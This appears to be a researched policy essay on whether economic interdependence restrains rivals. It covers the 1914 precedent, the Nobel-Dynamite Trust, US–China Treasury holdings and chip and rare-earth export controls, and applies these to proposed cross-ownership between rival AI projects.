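Gartzke and Lupu argue that 1914 is a poor test of whether trade prevents war, because a single war cannot show how many other wars trade prevented. They instead compare the crises of 1871 to 1913 in two groups of countries. The first consisted mainly of Britain, France and Germany, with Russia linked to them by trade. The second consisted of Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire, the Balkan states and Russia. In 1913, a country in the first group did an average of 10.3% of its trade with each other member, compared with 5% in the second.

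Crises in the first group ended peacefully. Britain and France came close to war over Siam in 1893 and East Africa in 1898, and Germany backed down over Morocco in 1905 and 1911. In 1904, the Russian navy fired on British fishing boats it mistook for Japanese warships, but Britain did not retaliate. In the second group, disputes led to wars in 1876, 1878, 1885, 1897, 1912 and 1913.

The First World War began in the second group, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Austria-Hungary had stopped importing Serbian livestock in 1906 to punish Serbia for moving closer to France and Bulgaria. Serbia found other buyers, so the two countries had little trade left to lose by 1914.

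Gartzke and Lupu also point out that Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which all depended heavily on trade, stayed neutral. Most of the countries that joined later, such as Bulgaria and Romania, depended on it much less. Spain is an exception, since it traded little and stayed out.

This evidence is suggestive, but it has at least two problems. First, many of the Western crises were about colonies, where a government could give way without endangering its own survival, whereas Austria-Hungary, with its many nationalities, feared that Serbian nationalism would break it apart. Second, the war became a European one when Germany declared war on Russia, its largest trading partner in the table, so interdependence was tested at that point and failed to prevent war.

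Gartzke and Lupu acknowledge that they found a correlation and have not shown that leaders backed down to protect trade. They claim only that the case against the commercial peace is weaker than most scholars assume.

### How alliances passed the decision to others

Gartzke and Lupu use alliances to explain why Germany and Russia fought this time. Germany had refused to back Austria-Hungary fully during the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, and Russia had told France that it would not fight even if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. Each retreat made another more damaging, because allies would stop believing promises of support. By 1914, each power had strengthened its commitments to its allies to persuade the other to back down. This left much of the decision to Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which had less to lose from a break in trade.

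Gartzke and Lupu add that interdependence may have made both sides overconfident. Each knew that war would be ruinous for the other, so each expected the other to back down. They compare the crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a country gains 10 if it stands firm and its opponent gives way, loses 10 if the reverse happens, and loses 100 if both stand firm and go to war. It should stand firm only if it thinks the chance that its opponent will do the same is below 10%. If it puts that chance at 12%, it gives way. Now suppose that closer economic ties raise the loss from war to 200. The threshold falls to 5%, which should make the country more cautious. But if it reasons that its opponent also has more to lose, and cuts its estimate from 12% to 4%, it stands firm.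 If the opponent reasons in the same way, they go to war.

Economic ties do make war less likely when both sides judge each other correctly. In the version of this game where neither side can predict the other's choice, raising the cost of war from 100 to 200 lowers the chance that each side stands firm from 10% to 5%, and the chance of war from 1% to 0.25%. The danger comes from assuming that the other side is certain to give way because it also has a stake in peace.

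### Whether trade made the war more likely

Others think that economic ties helped cause the war. Copeland, whose theory concerns the trade that leaders expect in the future, argues that Germany feared losing access to markets and raw materials. Germany and Russia had been raising tariffs against each other before the war. Gartzke objects that Copeland's distinction between present and future trade makes little difference, because a country deciding whether to fight can only lose trade that has not happened yet. Even if Gartzke is right, Germany could still have feared losing that access.

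Rowe (2005), in *The Tragedy of Liberalism*, agrees with liberals that trade constrains governments from using military force, but he argues that this constraint was one of the main causes of the war. In the standard trade model he uses, trade raises the incomes of whichever groups a country has in abundance. If a country has many workers, for example, wages rise and soldiers cost more. Rowe, as quoted in First Things' *Globalization and peace*, says liberals also expect trade to create powerful social classes with an interest in peace. These effects can leave a government less able to deter an aggressor.

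This argument is hard to test, because nobody can observe how strong Europe's armies would have been without trade. But Mulligan's account suggests that dependence also pushed governments to build up military strength. After the withdrawal of French capital helped force Germany to back down over Morocco in 1911, Germany enlarged its army, partly to contain France. The French government also steered investment towards Russia's and Serbia's military strength. On this account, financial pressure worked in the short term but made the next crisis more dangerous.

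### Interdependence as a British weapon

British planners saw Germany's dependence on world trade as a weakness they could attack. According to Engelsberg Ideas, they studied ways to use naval and financial power to destroy Germany's economy in a future war. In *Planning Armageddon* (2012), the historian Nicholas Lambert argues that the Admiralty planned to use Britain's dominance of shipping, insurance, banking and communications to cause a rapid German collapse.

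According to Lambert, the government began carrying out this plan in August 1914 but soon retreated because of the damage to British business and to neutral countries, above all the United States. Other historians doubt that ministers ever fully committed to it. If Lambert is right, interdependence restrained Britain only after the war had started, by limiting the methods it used.

Governments also sometimes keep trading with their enemies during a war. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade* argues that products differ in how long they take to add to an enemy's military strength. A government can therefore continue some profitable trade while fighting, which reduces the expected loss from starting a war.

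### What investors failed to see

Financial ties can restrain governments only if investors notice danger early enough for falling prices to act as a warning. In *Political risk and the international bond market*, Ferguson (2006) used prices and commentary from the financial press to study how London investors reacted to political events. Those events appeared to affect bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. His research suggests that prices barely reflected the danger of a general war until late July 1914. The London Stock Exchange had closed by 31 July, so many investors could no longer sell.

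Investors knew that a major war would be expensive, but they seem to have thought it unlikely. Ferguson's 2005 working paper quotes *The Economist*, which thought it "obvious" that such a war would force governments to borrow heavily and would drive up interest rates. In *Earning from History?* (2008), Ferguson suggests that plentiful money had lulled investors into a false sense of security. Years of crises that ended peacefully may have had a similar effect.

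Shares in a rival's AI company could have the same problem. Investors might keep them throughout a confrontation because earlier confrontations had ended well, and a high share price would give both governments little information about the risk of an attack.

### The Nobel-Dynamite Trust

The closest precedent for cross-ownership between AI rivals is the Nobel-Dynamite Trust, a London holding company that in 1886 combined British and German companies founded on Alfred Nobel's inventions. *Ausländische Industrie-Gesellschaften*, a German reference work from the war years, explains that shareholders exchanged their shares in the separate companies for shares in the trust. The owners shared profits and losses mainly to keep their income steady, because an accident could close an explosives factory for months. A related contract of 1889 pooled the dynamite companies' profits with those of several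 German gunpowder makers and was meant to run until the end of 1950.

German companies made up about 45% of the trust's holdings by face value at the pre-war exchange rate. The trust's Glasgow company had made cordite, a propellant for guns, for the War Office since 1897 (Grace's Guide, *Nobels Explosives Co*).

The joint ownership lasted several months into the war. In June 1915, an MP asked why the Admiralty had not acted against the trust, a company with German directors that supplied explosives to Germany. According to Hansard (1915), the official record of Parliament, the minister replied that the trust had nine British and five German directors, that the Germans were understood to have resigned, and that the trust was already dissolving itself. He saw no reason to interfere, because the trust had made neither country dependent on the other for ammunition. That also meant it gave neither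 government much reason to avoid war.

The two sides agreed to separate and backdated the split to 1 January 1914. Holders in Germany could exchange £50 of trust shares for a 1,000-mark share in the Hamburg dynamite company, plus 120 marks for the 1914 financial year. Since £50 was worth about 1,020 marks before the war, the face value was almost unchanged. The British assets went to the Glasgow company, which became "a separate all-British company" in August 1915. A minister told Parliament that the exchange was "absolute" (Hansard, 1916).

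Critics have seen this as a favour to the arms business. Arming All Sides' *Ig-Nobel Dynamite Trust* (2014) accuses politicians of granting licences to avoid the letter of the laws against trading with the enemy.

Through the exchange, these owners kept property of some value even in a world war, probably because each side had assets in the other's territory to bargain with. But the exchange also removed any restraint that the trust had provided, because British investors no longer lost money when a German explosives factory was destroyed.

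### Seizures of enemy property

Many other owners had no such exchange. Britain put enemy property under official control and closed or sold enemy-owned businesses. After the United States entered the war in 1917, Congress created an Alien Property Custodian to take over German assets. The custodian sold the American business of the drug company Bayer to an American firm. The government also sold thousands of German chemical patents to the Chemical Foundation, a new organization that licensed them to American manufacturers. The Treaty of Versailles then let the Allies keep German private property, leaving Germany to compensate the owners.

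Seizing patents was especially attractive because it transferred technology as well as money. A country that cancels a rival's shares in one of its AI companies keeps the dividends, while one that seizes a rival's data centre on its soil also gains compute. A country that places chips in a rival's territory therefore gives that rival more to gain from breaking the agreement than if it sold the rival shares in a company at home.

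Property could also become worthless without being seized. Ferguson shows that inflation had destroyed the value of German government bonds by 1923, although later reforms restored part of it. An AI shareholder could similarly keep its legal rights while the host government taxed away the profits or moved the work to another company.

### How far the case applies to AI rivals

The outbreak of war in 1914 shows that heavy trade and some joint ownership do not guarantee peace, even in an industry as important to war as explosives. It is weaker evidence of what a much larger stake held by a government would do, because private investors owned the Nobel trust and neither the British nor the German government stood to lose much from its collapse.

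The seizures also came after open war had begun, when every government expected to confiscate enemy property. The First World War is therefore weak evidence of whether shares would restrain a state from secret sabotage in peacetime, when it could expect to keep its shares.

In *What World War I can tell us about international commerce and war*, Gartzke and Lupu (2014) stress that the past is a useful guide only if economic ties affect war today as they did then. Nuclear weapons are one reason to doubt that, since the leaders of 1914 did not risk losing their main cities within hours.

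The role of allies in 1914 is easier to apply to AI. An agreement that gave the United States and China shares in each other's AI companies would leave out their partners, who might attack an AI project or start a crisis over something unrelated to AI. If either power had promised a partner unconditional support, that power's shares would do little to restrain the partner.

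## US–China holdings and the "balance of financial terror"

The Chinese state has lent the American government hundreds of billions of dollars, and at one time more than a trillion, whereas private investors owned most of the shares and loans that linked the great powers in 1914. If a financial stake in a rival restrains a government, the effect should be visible in US–China relations.

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, coined the phrase "balance of financial terror" in March 2004, modelling it on the nuclear balance of terror. The United States was importing far more than it exported and covering much of the difference by selling bonds to Asian governments. Summers conceded that Japan and China would hurt their own economies if they sold those bonds quickly, but he thought it imprudent for American stability to depend on such a balance. That October, in *The U.S. Current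 Account Deficit and the Global Economy*, Summers (2004) put the annual current account deficit at more than $600 billion, about 5.5% of GDP.

Setser (2024), a former US Treasury official, writes in *Power and Financial Interdependence* that China kept buying American bonds because, like other Asian governments, it wanted to stop its currency from rising against the dollar. China's central bank bought the dollars that came in and invested them abroad, which kept the yuan low and Chinese exports cheap.

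He also finds the nuclear comparison imprecise. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons, but the American government owned few Chinese bonds that it could sell in return. A sale would have hurt China through trade instead, because a damaged American economy would have bought fewer Chinese goods.

### What would happen if China sold

If China sold all its US Treasury bonds at once, banks, pension funds and other governments would buy them only at a lower price. A lower price means a higher yield, the annual return that a buyer earns. If ten-year yields rose from 4% to 4.5%, a ten-year bond paying 4% a year would lose about 4% of its value. Higher yields would also make new US government debt, mortgages and business loans more expensive.

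Estimates of how much a Chinese sale would raise yields vary. In a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Setser cites a study which found that five-year yields move by about 0.05 percentage points when foreign governments' holdings change by 1% of the outstanding stock. At that rate, if the whole market were worth $30 trillion, selling China's reported $564 billion would raise yields by just under 0.1 points. A sudden sale could have a larger effect. Around 2020, when China held far more, the investment blogger Klement estimated that selling everything overnight would move two-year yields by 0.8 points. He noted that they had fallen by a full point in the first weeks of the Covid-19 crisis.

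The effect on exchange rates depends on what China buys with the dollars. If it buys yuan, the yuan rises and Chinese exporters lose customers. If it buys euros, the euro rises instead. Setser once expected European central banks to respond by buying dollars and reinvesting them in American bonds. A cheaper dollar also helps American exporters. The economist Michael Pettis, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Memo to China* (2022), concluded that a Chinese retreat would either not affect the American economy or help it.

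China would lose money on any bonds it had not yet sold when prices fell. If all its Treasuries were ten-year bonds, a half-point rise in yields would cost it at most $22 billion. A fall in the dollar against the yuan could cost it much more. *U.S. Debt to China* (Drezner 2010), testimony to a congressional commission, estimated that a 10% rise in the yuan would cut the value of China's reserves by an amount equal to 3% of its GDP. China could avoid the loss on bond prices by letting its bonds mature and not replacing them, but that takes time and would not disrupt the market the way a sudden sale would.

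The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, could create dollars and buy the bonds itself. Quartz's *China's “nuclear option” in the US trade war would be economic suicide* quotes Setser's view that the Fed "can buy more than China can ever sell." Fed purchases would limit the damage to the United States and give China a better price, so both sides would lose less. The timing could be awkward, because the Fed began raising interest rates in September 2026 to reduce inflation, and buying bonds with new money would work against that.

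Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Global Imbalances and Power Imbalances*, argue that China would gain real power from selling its US bonds only if investors doubted that American debt was safe. As long as investors trust the debt, others will buy the bonds at a slight discount, and Washington could even profit by buying them back cheaply. If the debt grew so large that investors doubted it, a Chinese sale could start a run. Lenders fearing default or devaluation would demand higher interest, which would make both more tempting for Washington and the fear self-fulfilling.

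Clayton and colleagues use Britain during the Suez crisis as their historical example. Britain had fixed the pound at $2.80 and declared that its reserves should stay above $2 billion, so investors could see how close it was to running out. Britain could not create dollars, whereas the United States owes its debts in its own currency, which makes the same kind of run harder to start. They add that China might accept heavy losses if a crisis damaged the dollar's reputation and helped the yuan replace it.

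### Drezner on the limits of leverage

In *Bad Debts*, Drezner (2009) used military strategy's distinction between deterrence, which stops another state from acting, and compellence, which forces it to change what it is already doing. He concluded that China's holdings helped it resist American pressure but could not make Washington change its policies.

Drezner testified the following year that China's lending had no noticeable effect on American policy towards Taiwan, Iran or naval surveillance, or on the rules for foreign sovereign wealth funds. At most, it led to quieter American criticism on human rights and a delay to a presidential meeting with the Dalai Lama. After an arms sale to Taiwan, a Chinese general suggested dumping American bonds, but Drezner said such threats always seemed to come from officials with no influence over economic policy.

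China had more success with smaller countries. In 2007 it bought $300 million of Costa Rican bonds and gave $150 million in aid, and Costa Rica switched its diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing. A great power with many other lenders is harder to influence with money or threats. The Strauss Center's *Bad Debts* (2009) summarizes a talk in which Drezner said that a debt of a couple of billion dollars to China is a problem for the borrower, but a debt of $2.3 trillion is a problem for China.

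### Russia's alleged proposal in 2008

Drezner found that financial pressure works best when several creditors act together. Henry Paulson, the US Treasury Secretary in 2008, said Russia tried to arrange such joint action.

The target was Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that supported much of the American mortgage market. Investors considered their debt, known as agency bonds, nearly as safe as Treasuries, although the government had not explicitly guaranteed it. By mid-2008, the housing slump was threatening both companies, and China owned $527 billion of long-term agency bonds, slightly more than its $520 billion of Treasuries.

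Paulson wrote in his memoir that he heard of the Russian plan at the Beijing Olympics. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Asked China to Dump U.S. Bonds, Book Claims*, he said Russia had made a "top-level approach" to China about selling large amounts together to force Washington to rescue the companies. China declined. The Kremlin denied the story, according to Raw Story (2010), and HousingWire's *China denies discussing dumping US mortgage bonds* reports that China's Foreign Ministry denied any such discussion. Paulson's account is second-hand, and he wrote in a later book that he did not know how serious the Russians were.

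The sales figures are also disputed. Steil and Walker say in *The Dangers of Debt* that Russia sold $170 billion of agency debt during 2008 and China sold nearly $50 billion in the second half of the year. But Raw Story puts Russia's holdings at only $65.6 billion at the start of the year, so the two sources may be counting different kinds of bonds. Setser puts the fall in China's holdings at $37 billion and thinks maturing bonds, rather than sales, could explain most of it.

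Steil and Walker argue that the selling worsened the credit crunch and helped force the government to take over both companies in September. Setser thinks a rescue would have happened anyway, because the American mortgage market depended on the companies and China owned only about 7% of their debt. He accepts that Paulson feared Chinese sales and that this influenced how he dealt with Beijing.

Beijing was also afraid. Paulson thought large losses on the bonds could have caused a political crisis in China, and Chinese leaders pressed him to protect their investment. According to an opinion article in The Japan Times (2015), they told him they would not sell, but would not buy until others did. This is probably the clearest case of mutual financial fear keeping one great power from harming another. But the restraint was temporary. The Fed bought agency bonds in 2009 and 2010, which let China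 reduce its holdings to about $200 billion without pushing prices down.

Russia's alleged plan also shows that a stake can give its owner a motive for aggression. A forced rescue would have made the remaining agency bonds safer, so Russia could have hurt the United States while protecting part of its own investment.

### China's smaller holdings in 2026

China's reported Treasury holdings peaked at about $1.32 trillion in November 2013, according to TRT World's *China cuts US Treasury holdings to 17-year low*. By September 2026 they had fallen 57% to $563.9 billion, the lowest since July 2008 (Reuters' *Foreign holdings of US Treasuries fall in September*), and were well below Japan's $1.063 trillion.

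Part of the latest fall in China's holdings may be due to lower bond prices. The figures reflect changes in the bonds' value as well as sales, according to Mint's *Foreign Holdings of US Treasuries Decline by Most Since March*, and an index of Treasury prices fell 2.2% in September. If China's bonds fell by the same percentage, prices would account for about half of that month's $27 billion drop.

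China may also hold bonds through banks in other countries, which American statistics would record under those countries. UA.News' *China's officially recorded holdings of US Treasuries fell to $591 billion* reports that Setser estimates these holdings at $300 billion to $500 billion, mostly through Canada and Europe. World Journal's *中國拋售美債* notes that there is no direct proof of this and that trading by Canadian hedge funds could explain some of the growth in Canada's recorded holdings.

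Chinese leaders have a political reason to keep such holdings quiet. They were criticized at home for financing a rival, and the criticism grew when the state's investment in the American firm Blackstone lost 40% of its value. Shares in an American AI company could provoke a similar reaction. If a government hid its shares, the risk of losing money might still deter it from sabotage, but its rival would not be reassured by shares it didn't know about.

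### What the balance restrained

In 2008, Hillary Clinton asked how the United States could enforce its trade law against China, its banker. Washington has since become much more willing to confront China, restricting exports of advanced chips from 2022 and fighting a tariff conflict in 2025. Setser writes that fear of Chinese bond sales did not constrain Donald Trump.

China did not respond to the tariffs with a mass sale of Treasuries. Its holdings fell by about $54 billion, or 7%, between February and July 2025, according to InvestorsObserver's *TikTok deal masks deeper U.S.-China tensions as Beijing dumps Treasury holdings*. If China held back because it feared losses, the balance prevented a financial attack. But it may instead have expected the Fed to absorb the bonds, which would have made a mass sale ineffective. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so the episode does not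 show which is right.

The balance may also have stopped something worse than tariffs, such as an American refusal to repay China. But nuclear weapons, trade, and Washington's interest in keeping other lenders' trust would all have discouraged that too. The evidence better supports the view that mutual losses discouraged the sale itself but did little to discourage other hostile policies. Nuclear strategists describe a similar problem, the stability–instability paradox, in which a balance that deters total war leaves rivals freer to fight smaller conflicts. Secret sabotage of an AI project would be one of those smaller conflicts.

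China also had time to reduce its exposure. Setser calculates that China's visible American assets fell from 30% of its GDP in mid-2008 to under 10% by the end of 2023, partly because it lent more to developing countries instead. Rivals that exchanged AI shares could likewise sell them gradually over a decade, and the restraint would weaken without a crisis to draw attention to it.

### Why bonds differ from shares in AI

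A Treasury bond pays the same interest whether American AI companies succeed or fail, so in the payoff model, owning bonds leaves A's share of B's AI project at zero. Sabotage might raise the bonds' value, because frightened investors often sell shares and buy government debt. If an attack on an AI company lowered ten-year yields by half a percentage point, a ten-year bond would gain about 4%. Bonds would add to China's expected loss mainly through the risk that Washington would identify China as the attacker and freeze them, whereas shares in the company would lose value even if nobody identified the attacker.

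Investors in mainland China and Hong Kong also hold more than $750 billion of US shares, up 23% in a year, according to Reuters' *Ahead of Trump, Xi meeting, investors play both sides of AI divide* (September 2026). That is more than China's reported Treasury holdings, but the shares are in companies of every kind, and the owners include private investors whose losses a security ministry might ignore.

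| Holding or activity | Size | Who would bear a loss | Likely effect of sabotaging an American AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasuries reported for China | $564 billion | Mainly the Chinese state | Little change, or a gain |
| US shares held from mainland China and Hong Kong | Over $750 billion | Private and state investors, in unknown proportions | A loss, larger if other technology shares also fell |
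| Chinese and Hong Kong investors' part of US AI funding rounds | Unknown part of $8.9 billion | The investors in those rounds | A heavy loss if they had backed the target |

A 3% fall in all US shares would cost the investors in the second row about $22.5 billion. The Chinese state would gain slightly more than that if its Treasuries were all ten-year bonds and their yields fell by half a percentage point. Its actual gain would be smaller because it has been moving into short-term debt, but its accounts could still improve while Chinese savers lost money.

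American AI companies raised about $8.9 billion between January and mid-September 2026 in rounds that included at least one investor from China or Hong Kong, compared with about $436 million in all of 2023. These figures include the full value of each round, not just the Chinese investors' share, so a $10 million investment by a Hong Kong fund in a $1 billion round would add $1 billion to the total. Chinese money also reaches American technology companies through offshore funds whose holdings are mostly hidden, so the true Chinese stake could be higher or lower than any simple fraction of the total.

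Wall Street banks helped manage 19 Chinese high-tech share sales in 2026. The sales were worth $17.2 billion, nearly 30% of the money the sector raised. The banks earn fees for this work, so they have a reason to want more sales, but the work doesn't give them a $17.2 billion stake in the companies. They also appear as shareholders of Chinese chipmakers, though they usually hold the shares for clients. American investment rules still allow purchases of listed shares.

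One AI executive told Reuters that investors on both sides were betting that politicians would not "actually pull the trigger". If so, some of these holdings exist because investors expect relations to stay manageable, and the holdings may not be the reason relations stay that way. It is also hard to separate cause from effect in the trade studies. If investors lost confidence in relations, they would probably sell, leaving the two countries with less at stake just as the danger grew.

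## Chips, rare earths and shared data centres as mutual hostages

China's Treasury bonds gave it little power over Washington because other lenders, or the Federal Reserve, could replace it as a buyer. Advanced chips and refined rare earths are much harder to replace. American law controls where the best AI chips may go. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, according to the briefing *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*. Some of these metals keep the magnets in electric motors, guided weapons and data centre hardware working at high temperatures. Each country can therefore withhold something the other's AI industry needs, which makes them mutual hostages even without cross-ownership.

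### How a central position becomes a weapon

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, trace this kind of power to the networks that make up the world economy. New participants tend to connect to the nodes, such as banks, factories or internet exchanges, that already have the most connections, because those are the cheapest and most useful to deal with. A few hubs end up handling most of the traffic, and a company that wants to leave a hub has to persuade many others to leave with it. Businesses built these hubs to save money, and most of the hubs are in rich industrial countries, above all the United States.

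A government with legal authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways. It can read the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut an opponent off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either way, it needs laws that let it give orders to the hub's operator. With SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments, the United States and its allies could do both if they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' help, but it had no domestic institutions for shutting other countries out.

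Joseph Nye, a scholar of international relations, argued that "entanglement" between countries' economic and information systems discourages cyberattacks because an attacker may damage itself. Farrell and Newman answer that dependence is often lopsided and stays that way, so the country at the hub can coerce others with little harm to itself. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) accordingly defines weaponized interdependence as a bargaining advantage that an actor gains from its position in a network. Entanglement restrains both sides only when each would suffer badly from a break.

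Dependence on a supplier also protects the supplier more than it protects the buyer's rivals. If Chinese laboratories need chips that Nvidia designs and a Taiwanese factory makes, an attack on that factory would reduce China's own supply, whether or not anyone identified the attacker. An attack on OpenAI would reduce that supply only if Washington traced the attack to Beijing and stopped chip sales in response.

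### Moves and countermoves

The United States has tightened its limits on advanced chips since October 2022. In December 2024, after President Biden widened the restrictions on chip technology and equipment, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and defence systems. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban was widely seen as retaliation.

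In April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world, and China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Tariffs between the two countries were heading towards 150% before both sides paused to negotiate, according to Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended*.

The dispute escalated again that autumn. On 29 September, Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist, a change that DLA Piper's *US trade deal with China update* (2025) calls the Affiliate Rule. Ten days later, China issued a similar 50% rule. It also claimed authority over goods made in other countries, a first for its rare earth controls according to Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025).

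China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would have required foreign manufacturers to get a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and chipmaking materials if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. A $1,000 component containing $1 of Chinese dysprosium would have met that threshold. The ministry would have decided case by case on exports for making advanced chips or for researching AI with potential military uses, and would normally have refused exports to foreign military users.

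These rules would have made China's control of a raw material more like one of Farrell and Newman's hubs. Sellers would have had to declare the Chinese content to each new buyer and exporters to apply to Beijing, so the ministry could have learned who used the metals and for what. Shaping Tomorrow's *Suspended, Not Dismantled* (2026) reports that even without the October rules, Chinese exporters now ask for much more detail about their customers' end uses. It also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that full implementation would put $6.5 trillion of annual output outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion in the United States.

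Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would suspend the October rules and issue general licences for several minerals. The United States would cut some tariffs by ten percentage points and suspend the Affiliate Rule for a year. The White House calls the licences a "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023. The law firm Pillsbury gives a narrower account, in which China kept its ban on exports to American military users and announced no change to the April licensing rules.

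Later events support Pillsbury. In May 2026, more than six months after the truce, Trump went to Beijing and obtained another promise from China, which said it would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of rare earths and other minerals, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

In September 2026, the United States and China extended their trade truce by two months, from 10 November to 10 January 2027. Washington had considered three to six months and Beijing had wanted a longer period of stability, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир'я до 2027 року*. On 24 November, China also extended its suspension of the 2024 minerals ban.

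| Measure | Introduced by | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on advanced AI chips for Chinese companies | United States, from October 2022 | In force, and extended to rented computing on 19 November |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | China, December 2024 | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports with military uses to American military users | China, December 2024 | In force |
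| Licences for seven rare earths | China, April 2025 | Still required |
| Licences for foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | China, October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

The day after China's extension, Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on Chinese goods. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Deterrence or a pause

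The best evidence of mutual deterrence is how quickly the two governments reached the Busan agreement. Three weeks after China published its October rules, each agreed to suspend its widest new measure. The restraint also held in November 2026, when China extended its suspension of minerals controls eight days after Washington announced restrictions on Chinese companies' access to rented chips. But the truce covers tariffs, licences and purchases, so it shows only that each side hesitated to use its chokepoint in full. It is weak evidence of whether either would hesitate to sabotage an AI project in secret.

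Both countries are also using the truce to reduce their dependence on each other. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief, why firms may not reverse* reports that American imports from China fell by about $130 billion in 2025, and that other suppliers replaced roughly two-thirds of that. Companies that have paid to find new suppliers tend to keep them, even at higher prices. Shaping Tomorrow reports that on 22 June 2026 China barred anyone, anywhere, from supplying ten American companies with Chinese goods that have military uses. Two of those companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to build an American supply of rare earths.

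Most rare earth projects outside China will not produce at scale before about 2035, according to *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, a former adviser to China's Foreign Ministry, said that Beijing could live with a two-month extension because the Americans could not become independent in that time and would come back to ask for magnets. He treats American dependence as bargaining power that China wants to keep. *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon* (Teer 2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, is similarly sceptical and has a chapter called "The Busan Façade".

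A hypothetical example shows why such a truce may not last. Suppose that a country cut off from the other side's supplies loses 10 a month until it finds replacements, which would take country A 36 months and country B 108. If the truce broke now, A would lose 360 and B 1,080, so neither would break it for a gain of 200. But if each month of truce brings both countries a month closer to replacing the other's supplies, then after 17 months A would lose only 190 from a break and could profit from it. B would still lose 910.

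B's 108 months represent the nine years, from 2026 to 2035, that America may need to replace Chinese rare earths. Nobody has a comparably firm estimate of how long China needs to replace American chips, so it is uncertain which country will end its dependence first. The dangerous period begins when one country has nearly done so and the other is still dependent. The dependent country might also act early if it expects to lose its supplies, as Copeland's theory of expected trade predicts.

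Observers disagree about whether China planned this. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* describes four decades of deliberate policy to control supplies that others need. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, summarized in Digi24's *Cea mai puternică armă din arsenalul Chinei*, describes a spiral in which each government's attempt to protect itself alarms the other. The two 50% rules came ten days apart, which fits a spiral, while China's listing of American mining companies fits a plan to preserve its monopoly. Both sides could gain from giving up their widest controls if the spiral theory is right, but China has less reason to let American dependence end if it is following a plan.

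### Keeping China dependent on American chips

Some people in the American debate want to sell China more chips. They argue that if Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they will write their software for those chips, leaving Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers and less experience. Washington would then keep the power to stop sales in a crisis. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument and has lobbied for looser controls, but the argument could still be right.

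The main weakness of chip sales as a deterrent is that the buyer can refuse to become dependent. In May 2026, China banned imports of some Nvidia chips while Nvidia's chief executive was in Beijing with Trump. Semafor interpreted the ban as a sign that Beijing was determined to make its own advanced chips. Chips that China had already bought would also keep working after an embargo, so Washington could threaten only future supplies. In the meantime, China would use the chips it had to train competing models.

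The United States cannot take back chips sold to China, but when a Chinese company rents time on chips in Malaysia, the chips stay outside China and the owner can end access immediately. Rented chips are therefore a better hostage for Washington than sold ones, provided that Washington can give orders to the owner. Chinese demand for rented computing continued in 2026. *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, rented out computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies.

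The United States chose to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips instead of preserving it as leverage. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters and data centre operators anywhere in the world need a licence to use these chips to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity, in one data centre or in several that work as one. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how total processing performance is calculated. Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

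The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore describes the rule on remote access as a significant policy change and questions whether the department has the authority to make it. Courts or a later administration may overturn the rule. For now, China is refusing some American chips while Washington restricts access to others, so neither government seems to value dependence as a guarantee of peace.

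### The silicon shield

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's best ones. The journalist Craig Addison's 2001 book *Silicon Shield* popularized the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack. On this view, China would avoid a war over Taiwan because it would lose chips that its own factories need, and the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs the chips too.

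Critics doubt that China would weigh the matter this way. Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory, so the threat of lost chips may have little effect on a decision about sovereignty. American export controls have also reduced what China would lose by limiting the chips that Taiwanese factories can make for Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways factories can accept advanced designs from companies that Washington has not approved. The second claim weakens as TSMC and others build plants in the United States, since Washington would then need Taiwan's factories less.

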